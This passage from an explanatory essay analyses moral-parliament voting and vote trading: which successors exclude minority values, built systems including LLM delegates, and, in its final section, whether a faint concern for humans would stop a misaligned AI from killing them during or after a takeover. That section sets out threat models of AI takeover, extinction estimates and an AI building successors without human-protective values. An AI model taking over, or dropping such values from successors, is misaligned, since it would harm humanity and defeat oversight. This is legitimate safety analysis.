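Lloyd also considers what happens if the agent does the wrong thing at the first date, for example by spending everything on E when the contract required D. He says she should still spend everything on F at the second date. The theory that favours F then gets everything it bargained for, although she never gave up anything in return. Lloyd replies that the theory that favours D got what it bargained for, in a sense, because it determined what she ought to have done.

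### Successors that leave out a minority

A minority view is in greater danger if the parliament can vote on who sits in it. Participants discussed this problem at two MIRIx Boston workshops, local research meetings supported by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety nonprofit. They considered an AI that combines several value systems by something like a vote. The AI is about to build a more powerful successor, and one option is a successor that represents only some of those systems. Every system it includes will vote for it, and the rest will vote against it. The participants called this the problem of ensemble stability.

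Suppose value system A has 60 delegates, B has 30 and C has 10. A successor that represents only A and B wins by 90 to 10. A's share of the votes rises from 60% to two-thirds, B's from 30% to one-third, and C's falls to zero. A's delegates can then propose a successor that represents only A and win by 60 to 30. Under majority rule, they could also do this at the start and win by 60 to 40.

Requiring a larger majority for successors doesn't necessarily help. If the threshold is two-thirds, A can't act alone, but A and B together can remove C. A then has 60 of the remaining 90 votes, which is exactly two-thirds, and can remove B. If B sees this coming, it has a reason to protect C. If the threshold is three-quarters, B would be safe after C's removal, so it wouldn't have that reason to protect C. A unanimity rule would protect C, but it would also let C block any successor and demand concessions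 for its consent.

One participant later wrote in an online discussion of Bostrom's proposal that the group had looked for a voting system that reliably avoids such successors but found none. The alternative was a special rule for votes on successors, but this would need a definition of "successor" without loopholes, which the participant thought would be hard to write.

One reason, suggested in a reply in the same discussion, is that building a successor for A and B is almost the same as A and B forming a permanent majority bloc. They could agree to always vote together without building anything, and a rule about successors wouldn't stop them.

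The reply noted one difference. In the pretended lottery, delegates expect a separate draw for each future decision, whereas a successor would settle all of them at once. This matters if one decision affects the value of another. Suppose C's main project succeeds only if C wins two particular votes. With separate draws, C has a 10% chance of winning each, so the project has a 1% chance. If C instead has a 10% chance of getting a successor that represents only C, the project also has a 10% chance.

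The same reply argued that the pretended lottery might help. Before the value systems know which successors will come up for a vote, and in what order, each could gain from a general agreement to reject any successor that excludes one of them. But a system that knows it will have the first chance to exclude its rivals might refuse to join.

The agreement can fail in this way with the same 60, 30 and 10 delegates. Suppose each value system will get to propose a successor that represents it alone, and everyone votes for their own and against the others. A expects ordinary bargaining without any such successor to give it 75% of the value of complete control. If A's proposal comes first, A believes it has a 60% chance of complete control and a 0.4 × 0.7 × 0.9 = 25.2% chance that all three proposals fail and bargaining continues. Together these are worth 0.6 + 0.252 × 0.75, or about 79% of the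 value of complete control, so A refuses to sign. If the order is random, the average over the six possible orders is 67.5%, so A signs.

These are A's expectations under a lottery that never takes place. In the actual count, A's proposal passes by 60 to 40. Even if A has signed the agreement, it would gain by breaking it when its turn comes, just as the permissive delegates would gain by breaking their promise about meat. The permissive delegates would risk losing future trades, but once A's successor exists, B and C have no votes to withhold.

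## Moral parliaments that have been built and tested

Several groups have written software that gives moral theories weights and uses a set procedure to reach a decision. Properly testing Bostrom's prediction about small delegations would require theories of unequal weight that can give up votes on one issue to win another. None of the systems below meets that requirement, though some come close.

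### Language models as delegates

In the most recent experiments, language models act as delegates for people instead of moral theories. In *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (2026), each agent represents a human perspective in the development of AI policy. The researchers had agents interact on a range of AI safety topics, then tried a simplified version with 746 people, who preferred it to a process with a single AI. This is evidence about how people like to be represented, but not about whether a perspective with few agents won anything.

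*Digital Pantheon* (2026) comes closer to vote trading. Its agents represent political parties negotiating a coalition agreement in a multi-party system such as Belgium's. Such an agreement covers many issues, so a small party can give way on some clauses to keep others. The software traces every clause to a party and its manifesto, and the researchers compared the simulated agreement with the one the real parties adopted. A similar record for moral theories would show which issues the delegates of a theory with 10% credence won and what they gave up in return.

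*LLM Economist* (2025) simulates plain majority rule among agents who elect one of themselves each year to set taxes. In a run with three agents, two kept electing each other, and the third ended up about 25% worse off. Any two agents make a majority, so the third could in principle have offered one of the others a better deal, but the pair held. In another scenario, changes of leader raised welfare, so a permanent majority isn't inevitable.

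A moral parliament also needs delegates that stick to their theories, and language models may not. *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One* (2025) reports that groups of identical models became more utilitarian after discussing moral dilemmas than the same model was when reasoning alone. A parliament of such delegates might favor utilitarianism more than the person's credences justify.

In *Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate* (2025), pairs of models debated 1,000 everyday dilemmas for up to four rounds. GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet agreed immediately on 66.1% of them, agreed later on 24.5%, and never agreed on 9.4%. For GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash, the figures were 53.6%, 29.0% and 17.4%. Later agreement required at least one model to change its verdict, and a delegate persuaded to do so gives up its vote without getting anything in return. Newer models have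 replaced all three and may behave differently.

### The Automated Moral Parliament

Ouwerx, Forster and Ragoler (2023), in *Automated Parliaments*, designed a system whose delegates represent moral theories: utilitarianism, deontology (which judges acts by rules) and virtue ethics (which judges them by the character they express). They took the idea from Newberry and Ord but built and tested only one part of the system.

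In the full design, each delegate consists of three models. A generator writes an answer to a moral question from the delegate's point of view, a modifier rewrites the other delegates' answers, and an evaluator scores answers from 0 to 1. In the paper's example, twenty people stranded on an island must share a limited supply of food. The deontologist proposes equal shares, the utilitarian proposes giving more to those who can help the group survive, and the virtue ethicist proposes feeding those in need. Every delegate then edits every answer except its own. The system weights the scores by credence, adds them up for each final answer, and picks the answer with the highest total.

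This is range voting, with scores from 0 to 1. The introduction describes delegates who debate and then vote, believing a lottery will decide, but the detailed procedure has no such vote. A theory with 1% credence can change an answer's total by at most 0.01, so its delegate can't dictate the result by claiming enormous stakes. That delegate still edits as many answers as the delegate for a theory with 98% credence, because credence affects only the final scores. The system also takes one question at a time, so the delegates have nothing to trade.

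Ouwerx and colleagues tested only the evaluators. They gave Claude, Bard and ChatGPT 40 answers to moral questions, each with three scores chosen by humans. For example, the answer that humans may ethically eat meat scored 0.4 for deontology, 0.7 for utilitarianism and 0.5 for virtue ethics. The models then scored 20 new answers on each theory. For comparison, the same models gave each answer a single score without seeing any examples. The table shows the sum of the squared differences from the human scores, so lower is better.

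| Model | One score, no examples | Three scores, after examples |
|---|---|---|
| Claude | 4.60 | 2.98 |
| Bard | 12.23 | 3.39 |
| ChatGPT | 10.6 | 3.78 |

The average improvement was 57.3%, but the comparison is unfair to the single-score models because one score can't match theories that disagree. One of the 40 examples, which approves of lying to prevent greater harm, has scores of 0, 1 and 0.3. The best possible single score for it, 0.43, still has a total squared error of 0.53. The single-score models also had no examples to learn from, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from separating the theories. The test didn't use credences or choose between answers, so it doesn't show how a minority view would fare.

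The designers foresaw some ways delegates might cheat. For example, a modifier might keep the original answer but add that following it would be immoral and that one should do something else. Letting modifiers only add text would stop them from deleting their rivals' answers but would not prevent this trick.

### Agents trained on trolley problems

Early work by Ecoffet and Lehman tested complete decision rules, though only in tiny simulated worlds. They used reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error to maximise a reward. Each moral theory supplied its own reward, and the agent had to find a compromise between them. They aimed for "proportional say", in which a theory's influence depends on its credence and not on the size of its rewards. They proposed two rules, Nash voting, which gives each theory an equal budget of votes, and variance voting.

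The worlds were grids based on the trolley problem. In the simplest, a trolley will hit X people unless the agent diverts it toward one bystander. Under utilitarianism, every harm counts, so diverting is worth −1 and doing nothing is worth −X. Under deontology, only harms the agent causes count, so diverting is worth −1 and doing nothing is worth 0.

Under Nash voting, the theory with more credence always won, however large X was, so a minority view got nothing. The agent then faced two trolley problems in a row, and the theories' vote budgets were not refilled between them. The number of people at risk in the second problem was unknown during the first. When the stakes in the first problem were low, the theories saved votes for the second. As with storable votes, a theory could move its own votes between decisions but could not trade them for another theory's votes.

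In another world, which tested compromise, the agent could also stop the trolley by pushing a large man onto the tracks, and diverting it would harm two people.

| | Push the man | Divert toward two people | Do nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarianism | −1 | −2 | −X |
| Deontology | −4 | −1 | 0 |

Diverting is neither theory's first choice, so Nash voting selected it only occasionally and, apart from minor glitches, only when the theories had trained without knowing which opponent they faced. This suggests that tactical voting was part of the reason it was selected so rarely.

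Variance voting removes the tactics by computing each theory's votes directly from its values. The agent chooses the action a with the highest total of

C × (Q(a) − μ) / σ

over all the theories. Here C is the theory's credence, Q(a) is the value it gives to the action and everything likely to follow, μ is the average value of the available actions, and σ measures how widely its values typically spread. Dividing by σ is the equal-variance scaling already proposed for Maximise Expected Choiceworthiness.

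For example, if we treat the problem as a single decision with X fixed at 10, the agent chooses the compromise of diverting the trolley whenever its credence in utilitarianism is between about 23% and 88%. A 30% credence in a theory is therefore enough to get a compromise, but 10% is not. In the experiments, variance voting also chose the compromise when the credences were fairly similar, and chose it more often as the stakes rose.

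The voting method's weakness appeared when Ecoffet and Lehman added a "doomsday" action to the simplest world. The action is worth −300 under utilitarianism and −10 under deontology, so it is never the best option under either. But it widens the spread of utilitarian values much more than the spread of deontological ones, which shrinks the utilitarian vote on everything else. With X fixed at 10, and again treating the problem as a single decision, the agent diverts the trolley only if its credence in utilitarianism is above 50%. Adding the doomsday action raises that threshold to about 77%. The rat research had a similar effect on Abdullah's grant programme. In both cases, removing options that every theory rejects solves the problem, but Ecoffet and Lehman saw no obvious way to extend the fix to harder cases.

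They didn't test variance voting on a problem like the ten decisions, but the result can be calculated. For a choice between two options, σ is half the gap between them, and the rule averages σ² over all the decisions. This gives an overall σ of 15.8 for the strict view and 4.75 for the permissive view, if the permissive view values meat at 1. On meat, the strict vote is 0.1 × 100 / 15.8 = 0.63 and the permissive vote is 0.9 × 1 / 4.75 = 0.19. The strict view therefore wins on meat and loses the other nine decisions, as it would after a full swap.

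So a minority view can win its most important issue without trading, but over a narrower range of values than with trading. With variance voting, the strict view wins on meat only if the permissive view values meat at less than about 3.4, whereas the permissive delegates would agree to a full swap at any value up to 10. If meat were the only decision, the permissive view would win, so the result still depends on which decisions are grouped together.

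Ecoffet and Lehman also warned that under Nash voting, a theory might steer the agent into situations with high stakes for its rivals, to make those rivals use up their votes. Ecoffet and Lehman did not test this tactic, which resembles the delegates' threats. Training was often unstable, and in some cases a stable outcome may not exist.

*Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning* (2025) describes a planner that gives low-priority moral theories even less influence by ranking theories instead of weighting them. In its main example, stealing insulin is the best plan under a utilitarian theory, and waiting is best under an absolutist theory. If the absolutist theory ranks higher, the planner waits, and it uses the utilitarian theory only to choose among plans that are equally good under the absolutist theory. The planner needs a separate procedure to decide between theories of equal rank.

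### Rethink Priorities' tool for donors

The research organisation Rethink Priorities built its Moral Parliament Tool for people who are unsure how to divide money among charities. The user fills a parliament with delegates for different worldviews, each of which combines moral views with an attitude to risk. Each worldview has weights from 0 to 1 for considerations such as the welfare of humans, fish or invertebrates, the interests of future people, pleasure, and justice. The tool's Kantian worldview, for example, gives full weight to humans and none to other animals. The tool includes nineteen hypothetical projects, which differ in whom they benefit, how much good they would do and how likely they are to succeed. The software calculates each project's value under each worldview, and the user chooses a rule for combining the results.

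The developers used it to model the effective altruism community, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with limited resources. In a 2019 survey of the community, about 67% of respondents identified most with utilitarianism, 12% with other views that judge acts by their consequences, 8% with virtue ethics and 3.5% with deontology. The developers gave two-thirds of the delegates to forms of utilitarianism and the rest to other worldviews. The delegates considered three projects in global health, three in animal welfare and three aimed at preventing global catastrophes.

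| Rule | Where the money goes |
|---|---|
| My Favourite Theory | Preventing global catastrophes |
| Maximise Expected Choiceworthiness | Shrimp welfare and AI risk |
| Ranked choice voting | Shrimp welfare only |
| Approval voting | Several causes, with little for global health |
| Moral Marketplace and Nash bargaining | The widest spread of projects |

Ranked choice voting repeatedly eliminates the option with the fewest first choices and transfers its votes until one option has a majority. In the tool, delegates approve any division of the money that gives them at least 80% of the value of their ideal division.

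The same small delegation can therefore get nothing, a large part of the money, or a share equal to its credence, depending on the rule. Rethink Priorities concludes that the choice of rule matters a lot and that uncertainty about moral theories leads to uncertainty about rules.

The choice of weights is also a weak point. The survey asked people which view they identified with most, so it didn't measure uncertainty within individuals. *Accounting for Context* (2026) identifies a further risk with moral preferences gathered from simulated situations. Many ways of combining them ignore the context of each judgement and can break the weak Pareto principle, under which an option everyone prefers should come out ahead. The paper compares this to Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern that holds in every group reverses when the groups are merged. If such an error affected the sizes of the delegations,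 bargaining among the delegates would not correct it.

The developers also tested how stakes affect the rules' results, using the Cassandra Fund, an imaginary project that raises public awareness of existential threats. In a parliament with equal numbers of delegates for every worldview, the fund did poorly under Maximise Expected Choiceworthiness, Nash bargaining and approval voting. When they made its effects ten times larger, the first two rules favoured it, but approval voting still didn't.

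The Nash bargaining result changed because enlarging one project makes it more valuable relative to the other projects under the same theory. Multiplying all of a theory's numbers by ten would not change the result. Rethink Priorities' *Metanormative Methods*, which explains the rules, states that the problem of intertheoretic comparisons arises for Nash bargaining too. This seems mistaken, at least for the formula itself.

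### Why the tool rarely finds a bargain

Under the tool's version of Nash bargaining, each worldview spends its own share of the money if there is no deal. The outcome differs from Moral Marketplace only if the delegates find a bargain, which Rethink Priorities says happens "somewhat rarely". For example, two delegates might have different first choices but the same second choice. If each has $100 and they pool their money, the second choice gets $200 instead of each favourite getting $100. If returns don't diminish, both gain if each values the second choice more than half as much as their favourite.

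This condition assumes that both sides contribute the same amount. Suppose instead that the minority contributes m dollars and the majority contributes x, and that each regards the other's favourite project as worthless. To the minority, a dollar spent on the shared project is worth a fraction s of a dollar spent on its own favourite. For the majority, the fraction is t. The minority gains if s(m + x) > m, and the majority gains if t(m + x) > x. If the majority has enough money, some value of x satisfies both conditions whenever s + t is greater than 1. For example, suppose s is 0.2 and t is 0.9, and the minority contributes its whole 10% of the budget while the majority contributes 50%. The minority's total rises from 0.1 to 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12, and the majority's rises from 0.9 to 0.4 + 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.94.

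In the tool, every party must gain from a bargain, so a third worldview can block a deal between two others that moves money away from something it favors. This rule prevents the kind of trade that made everyone worse off in Riker and Brams's example, but it also makes deals harder to find. A donor's worldviews often prioritize quite different groups, such as animals, people alive now and future generations, so few projects suit more than one of them.

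One of the people who implemented the tool had the impression that the results of Nash bargaining are very sensitive to the choice of default, and that true bargains can be quite rare with plausible defaults. For example, if the default is that there is no future at all, it is hard to find any bargain with anti-natalists, because they would be happy with that default. The implementer made this comment in a discussion of John (2025), *Deep Democracy as a promising target for positive AGI futures*, a post proposing that everyone's values should have some influence over the long-term future.

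The discussion includes a numerical example with two worldviews, one concerned with suffering everywhere and the other only with what happens locally. With the present world as the default, option A is worth 2 to the first and 10 to the second, and option B is worth 4 and 6. The products are 20 for A and 24 for B, so the formula selects B. If the default is instead the worst possible outcome, which is 10,000 below the present on the first worldview and 2 below it on the second, A's gains become 10,002 and 12, and B's become 10,004 and 8. A then wins by about 120,000 to 80,000, although only the default has changed.

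The tool comes closest of these systems to testing the prediction about minority views, since its worldviews can have unequal weights and bargain over several projects at once. But they bargain over shares of a budget instead of votes, and Rethink Priorities says the tool can't model bargains over time. It therefore can't represent a strict view that gives up its votes on nine decisions this year in return for winning on meat later.

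### What people consider a fair compromise

In *Intuitions of Compromise*, Moore, Choi and Levine (2024) tested whether people's judgements fit the Nash formula or a simple sum. They asked American adults recruited online to imagine that a health department wanted feedback on three proposals, each affecting three equal-sized groups, and to choose the "best compromise". In one scenario, the proposals reduce the average cost of a medical visit. One proposal saves the groups $1, $101 and $101, and another saves each group $51. The first has the larger sum, $203 against $153, but the second has the larger product, 132,651 against 10,201.

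Some participants saw only the numbers, while others also saw charts. In a bar chart, the proposal with the largest sum covers the most area, and in a three-dimensional chart, the one with the largest product fills the most space. The table shows the answers when the two rules favoured different proposals. Random guessing would give each rule's proposal about a third of the answers.

| Charts shown | Chose the largest product | Chose the largest sum |
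|---|---|---|
| Bar chart | 165 of 216 (76%) | 26 of 216 (12%) |
| Three-dimensional chart | 145 of 216 (67%) | 38 of 216 (18%) |
| Both | 158 of 216 (73%) | 24 of 216 (11%) |
| None | 116 of 216 (54%) | 37 of 216 (17%) |

People preferred the proposal with the largest product even when the only chart they saw was designed to highlight the sum. Without charts, only 42% chose the best proposal when both rules agreed on it, so some people probably found the numbers hard to interpret. People also preferred the product rule to one that subtracts an inequality penalty from the sum, and to one that helps the worst-off group most.

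But asking for the "best compromise" may lead people toward a middle option that they might not choose if asked what should be done. The results also depend on measuring gains from the present situation. If we measure them from a starting point $30 worse for every group, the two proposals in the example score about 532,000 and 531,400, and the formula switches to the one that gives one group almost nothing. Participants may simply have liked the equal savings, which don't depend on the starting point.

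Moore and colleagues gave the same problems to language models. When the rules disagreed, GPT-4 chose the option with the largest product more often than people did. But on the simpler set of problems, when the rules agreed, it did better than chance only if the prompt described how to calculate the product. Moore and colleagues also estimated how often the choice of rule matters, using data from the Moral Machine, a study of dilemmas involving self-driving cars. The two rules disagreed in 89 of 12,600 cases, or 0.7%.

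The study doesn't show how much influence people would give a small minority, because all the groups were the same size. It also looked at compromises between groups of people, who can each claim a fair share. Moore and colleagues caution that the same assumptions may not hold for values within one person. They suggest that future work could use a parliamentary structure or a negotiation in which the parties take turns.

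## Whether a small concern for humans would protect them from a powerful AI

Users of the Rethink Priorities tool choose the worldviews in their parliament. Developers have much less control over the values an AI picks up in training, and some researchers worry that a future system could take over the world in pursuit of aims its makers never intended. Others reply that even such an AI would probably care about humans a little, and that a little might be enough. Vote trading offers one way to spell out that reply:

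1. The AI has many values, and one of them is a faint concern for humans.
2. When its values conflict, the AI settles the matter by something like bargaining, and each value's influence depends on its share of the delegates.
3. Sparing humans costs the other values very little.
4. The delegates for the concern give up every other issue in return for this one, so the AI spares humans.

None of the main participants in this debate uses Bostrom's model to predict what an AI would do. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, came closest in a 2023 exchange with Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. He suggested measuring an agent's kindness by the share of its resources it would spend helping weaker agents get what they want or, if the agent resembles an economy of subagents, by the fraction of them that were kind before they bargained. Ryan Greenblatt (2025) made a related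 case in Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*. One reader commented on the notes that this way of measuring slight caring suits humans and "parliaments of subagents" but not a typical AI that learns by trial and error.

Other writers, including Ouwerx and colleagues, treat the parliament as something to build into an AI. In *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, Dale and Saad also recommend a parliamentary approach to giving AI acceptable values. The vote-trading calculations below are illustrative and do not come from any of these writers.

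### How small a share would be enough

The most useful number comes from an argument for the opposite conclusion. Yudkowsky (2024), in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*, considers an AI that surrounds the Sun with solar collectors, a structure called a Dyson sphere. Earth would get ordinary sunlight only if the AI left a gap. Earth's disc, with a radius r of 6.4 × 10⁶ metres, covers a tiny part of a sphere whose radius d is Earth's distance from the Sun, 1.5 × 10¹¹ metres. The fraction is

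πr² / 4πd² = r² / 4d² ≈ 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰.

As before, a majority accepts a full swap if v/V ≤ p/(1 − p), where v is the value to the majority of what it would concede, V is the value of everything else in dispute, and p is the minority's share of delegates. Suppose the AI otherwise values only energy, and the Sun's whole output is in dispute and counts as 1. If the majority would concede the sunlight that reaches Earth, v is 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ and V is 1 − v, so the condition reduces to v ≤ p. The concern for humans therefore needs about one delegate in 2.2 billion for the majority to accept the swap.

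If concern for humans has one delegate in a billion, the delegates for the AI's other values expect to lose a billionth of the Sun's output to the lottery when there is no deal. They would give up less than half as much by conceding Earth's sunlight, so they accept.

Human bodies need even less energy. Yudkowsky notes that a person runs on about 100 watts, so 800 gigawatts would be enough for everyone alive. That is about one part in 500 trillion of the Sun's output. If the AI supplied only this energy, its concern for humans would need roughly the same share of delegates.

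Yudkowsky objects that an AI has no reason to do something merely because it would take few resources. Bernard Arnault has about $170 billion, and the same fraction of his wealth is $77. A stranger can't expect him to hand over $77 just because he would hardly notice the loss. He would also have to want to. In the formula, an AI with no concern for humans has a p of zero, so it wouldn't protect them however few resources that took.

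In *Transcript: Yudkowsky on Bankless follow-up Q&A*, Yudkowsky agrees that an AI would have to care about humans only "by a very tiny fraction" to spare them. But he thinks making it care that much is as hard as making it care completely.

### Bargaining or adding up

An AI with several values could add them up on a common scale, as a person does under Maximise Expected Choiceworthiness, instead of bargaining between them. A comment on Greenblatt's notes gives the example of someone who values a peach at $5 and an apple at $0.05, and who buys only peaches rather than spending 1% of her fruit budget on apples. Similarly, the AI would weigh its concern for humans against what it gives up by sparing Earth. If sparing Earth means reaching one galaxy fewer, it loses about a hundred billion stars, even if that galaxy is only a billionth of what it could reach.

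An AI that would give up at most a thousand stars to keep humans alive would spare them if that required one star, but kill them if it required a galaxy. In a moral parliament, by contrast, only the ratio v/V matters, which is the share of its resources the AI would have to give up. Giving up one billionth is equally acceptable whether the AI is dividing up a single star or billions of galaxies.

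Greenblatt replied that he meant the kind of caring that leads an agent to spend a small fraction of its resources on something no matter how much it has. He said that even fairly utilitarian people probably wouldn't kill everyone on Earth to gain another galaxy. Another commenter thought this was a human insensitivity to scale that would badly damage a superintelligence's other abilities. That would be true if the AI ignored scale in everything it did, but an agent can set aside a billionth of its resources and still use the rest well.

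Harsanyi's theorem gives a better reason to doubt that the AI would bargain. To the extent that a very capable AI follows expected utility theory and respects unanimous preferences among its values, it adds up those values instead of having them bargain as they would in a moral parliament.

But an AI that adds up its values may also spare humans. Suppose its concern for humans scores 1 if they keep their sunlight and 0 if they don't, and its other values score the fraction of the Sun's energy they receive. If the concern has weight p and the other values have weight 1 − p, sparing Earth gives a total of p + (1 − p)(1 − v), and taking its sunlight gives 1 − p. The AI spares Earth if v ≤ p/(1 − p), which is practically the same condition as before. The outcome depends less on whether the AI bargains than on how it scales its values. If the other values score the number of stars they receive,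 their part of the total grows with every star the AI can reach, while the concern's part stays the same.

Yudkowsky expects training to give an AI a messy set of goals, perhaps a hundred of them. At least one would probably always be served slightly better by a little more energy, which is reason enough to enclose the whole Sun. This is a good argument about an AI with no concern for humans. But if the AI has a small concern for humans and decides like a moral parliament, the delegates for the goal that needs energy would lose only 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ of what they want by conceding Earth's sunlight, so they would still trade it for votes.

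The commenter with the peaches also describes an AI that chooses each action by chance, with higher odds for actions it values more. Such an AI would sometimes spare Earth out of a faint concern for humans if doing so took a single choice. But if sparing Earth took a plan with many steps, the AI could abandon the plan at each step. With a 1% chance of continuing at each of five steps, it would complete the plan one time in ten billion.

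### Whether the concern could make a trade

Even if the AI bargains among its values, its concern for humans may be too simple to take part. It might be little more than a reflex against harming a person the AI is dealing with. Some researchers call the many small value-like tendencies that training produces "shards". In *ricraz's Shortform*, the AI researcher Richard Ngo quotes an early statement of this theory, according to which shards "are not full subagents" and most of them pursue goals only in the sense that a bacterium or a thermostat does. A concern that simple could not accept a loss at one time in return for a gain at another.

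Ngo thinks there is a gradual spectrum from simple heuristics to agents. Ordinary human concerns, such as caring about other people's welfare, can combine into something much more like a utilitarian agent with long-range plans. The AI could also bargain on behalf of its concern for humans, as a person does for her moral theories when she imagines delegates for them. But it would then have to decide which of its tendencies should get delegates, and it might not give one to a reflex.

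The delegates who represent this concern also need something to offer. If they want only human safety and don't care how the rest of the Sun's energy is used, they have no opposing votes to give up. They can trade only if they also want some of the remaining energy, perhaps to support more people, or if the delegates for other values are competing with one another for it.

This problem disappears if each value starts with its own share of the resources, as in the proposals by Plant and Lloyd. If the concern for humans were given a billionth of the Sun's output, that share would cover all the sunlight Earth receives, with more than half left over. But the AI would have to keep setting that share aside as it grew more powerful, and it might build a successor without that concern.

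### The full cost of sparing humans

An AI that spared humans would probably lose more by delaying its expansion than by leaving them the energy they need. If it expanded its industry as fast as possible, it might boil the oceans or dismantle the biosphere. Greenblatt thinks that keeping humans alive would probably delay the expansion by less than a month, and very likely by less than a year. He estimates that the AI would lose well under a billionth of the resources it could eventually reach. In a 2023 reply to Soares (2023), *But why would the AI kill us?*, Christiano estimated the loss at between a billionth and a trillionth.

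The table applies the condition v ≤ p to several possible costs. Greenblatt supplies the figures for digital copies, preserving Earth and impatience. The last row is illustrative.

| What sparing humans involves | Cost to the other values | Share of delegates the concern needs |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping people only as digital copies | About 10⁻¹² of all resources | One in a trillion |
| Leaving Earth its sunlight | 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ of the Sun's output | One in 2.2 billion |
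| Preserving Earth during the expansion | Under 10⁻⁹ of all resources | At most one in a billion |
| A month's delay, for an impatient AI | Over 10⁻⁶ of what it values | More than one in a million |
| A takeover that is one percentage point less likely to succeed | 10⁻² of what it expects to gain | About one in a hundred |

Impatience matters because an AI that cares mostly about the near future would lose a lot by waiting a month. Greenblatt adds that such an AI would have less reason to take over and more reason to accept a deal from humans.

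Competition could mean that an AI has to give up much more to protect humans. A delay of a few days would matter little to the AIs as a group, but it could decide which of them gets the largest share of the universe. Christiano considers conflict between powerful AIs the most likely reason humanity would die after a takeover. If protecting people reduced one AI's expected share by a tenth, a concern with a billionth of its delegates would be far too weak.

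Soares argues that sparing humans would also be risky for the AI, because humans who have built one superintelligence could build another. He thinks it would be easier for the AI to destroy humanity than to monitor it well enough to prevent this. Someone replied in the same discussion that several superintelligent guards for every person would use little energy compared with human bodies. Even if the guards used a thousand times as much energy as the people, the total would be less than half a percent of the sunlight that reaches Earth.

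That answer is convincing once the AI is in full control, but not during the takeover. Christiano grants that a weak AI might find it easiest to win by killing most people. The last row of the table shows how quickly this changes the result, since a tiny risk of losing everything is a far greater expected loss to the AI than giving up Earth's sunlight. Greenblatt likewise doubts that a very small motivation to spare humans would prevent many of these deaths, though he points out that killing fewer people could help the AI keep human allies for a while.

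An AI might also never act on such a small concern. Greenblatt observes that people and organisations almost never pursue extremely small priorities well when these are unrelated to their other work. In a parliament, one delegate in a billion could offer the others a saving of only about 5.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ of the Sun's output. If negotiating used up more than they would save, they would ignore the offer.

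### Concern for the wrong thing

If the delegates representing an AI's small concern for humans trade votes successfully, they get what they want, which might not be what humans want. Yudkowsky and Soares make this objection under the question *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?* in the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that having some humanlike values is not the same as having all human values at a low weight. For example, an AI with drives resembling curiosity and a wish to conserve nature might preserve a version of humanity that it had edited to suit itself, just as conservationists might remove child-killing mosquitoes from nature if they could.

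Yudkowsky and Soares list ways things could go badly even if an AI acquired a preference for "free people getting what they want" and spent a billionth of the universe on it. The AI might grant every wish within an energy budget until someone wished for humanity's destruction. It might impose the values of the 2020s for tens of thousands of years. Or it might count all living things as nearly equal and build a paradise for nematodes, the most numerous animals. They offer these examples to show how many ways an AI could care slightly, and they expect the real outcome to be stranger.

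Yudkowsky and Soares expect an AI's preferences to distort one another, which is also an objection to the parliamentary picture. In Bostrom's model, each theory is complete, and its delegates don't change their aims because of what other delegates want. Even if the preferences stayed separate, trading could have an effect similar to distortion. If the delegates representing concern for humans regarded a slightly altered humanity as 99% as good as the real one, they would give up the last 1% for a small favour.

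In his 2023 exchange with Christiano, Soares compared an AI's small concern for humans with his own attitude to fish. He might pay $5 to satisfy the preferences of all fish, but not if he could instead spend it on helping them develop and learn the meaning of friendship. An AI willing to devote some resources to humans might similarly find something it would rather do with them than satisfy their preferences.

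Christiano thought this misdescribed ordinary kindness, since a person who tries to help other creatures and learns that they hate the help will usually try something else. Soares answered that creatures with inconsistent preferences might approve of each step and end up somewhere they would originally have rejected, much as a teenager with too much power might commit himself for life to a foolish philosophy. Christiano replied that an AI doesn't have to solve that problem to avoid killing everyone, since people who respect others' preferences often do so by leaving them to run their own lives.

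Soares said his exchange with Christiano had moved him somewhat toward expecting a misaligned AI to keep existing humans and warp them instead of killing them. That shift seems right, because an AI making almost any attempt to respect what humans want would recognize that they want to live. Christiano therefore has the stronger case about survival. But the AI could still get nearly everything else wrong, and giving a distorted concern for humans more delegates would only make its influence more secure. Delegates representing a faint wish to hurt humans could also win their issue by trading votes.

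### How likely the right kind of concern is

Christiano's main evidence that an AI might care about humans is that humans care about weaker creatures. He thinks people would spend far more than a millionth of their resources to protect the preferences of any weak agents that exist. A trillionth of humanity's yearly resources is only about $100, and people already spend far more than that on preserving the environment, treating fictional characters well and honouring gods they don't believe in. Human preferences are varied and messy, and an AI with equally messy preferences would have many chances to acquire a little kindness. It would also learn from human writing and be under pressure to appear kind, and training would put almost no pressure on it to lose such a small concern.

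Soares thinks that making an AI care even slightly about humans, in a way that lasts as it becomes more capable, is almost as hard as solving alignment entirely. Yudkowsky compares it to making a computer run Windows 11 for a tiny fraction of the time, which would still require programmers to write all of Windows 11. The comparison fits if caring about humans in the right way is as complicated as an operating system, but it is weaker if the AI only needs to notice what people object to and avoid doing it.

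The human example also supports both sides. Soares points out that the horse population fell dramatically after the invention of the automobile, and that some horses remain because some people like them. Such concern could save a species while most of its members disappear. An answer in *What are the best arguments for/against AIs being "slightly 'nice'"?* (2024) adds that human kindness depends on whom people count as part of their group, and has often been zero for everyone else.

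Christiano found one objection compelling. Evolution shaped human kindness before people were very clever, whereas developers keep training an AI as it becomes more intelligent. He agreed that if kindness were a serious handicap during that training, the AI would eventually lose it.

Greenblatt initially estimated an 85% chance that a misaligned AI in control of the world would have at least a small motivation to keep humans alive, either from its own values or because others, such as aliens, would offer it something in return. He put the chance that this motivation would exist and be strong enough to prevent mass death from industrial expansion at about 70%. After including other causes of death, he expected about half of all living people to die after a takeover and put the chance of extinction at about 25%.

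He later became somewhat more pessimistic about industrial expansion. In the comments on his notes, he estimated about a 35% chance that the AI itself would care enough to spend more than one part in ten billion of its resources on keeping humans alive. A reader of the version on Redwood Research's site estimated only a 1% chance that training would give the AI preferences that save humans, reasoning that if developers managed to instil real care for humans, a takeover would be unlikely. Another reply to Greenblatt estimated that about 89% of people would die after a takeover, partly because an AI might act erratically instead of calculating how few resources it needs to keep humans alive.

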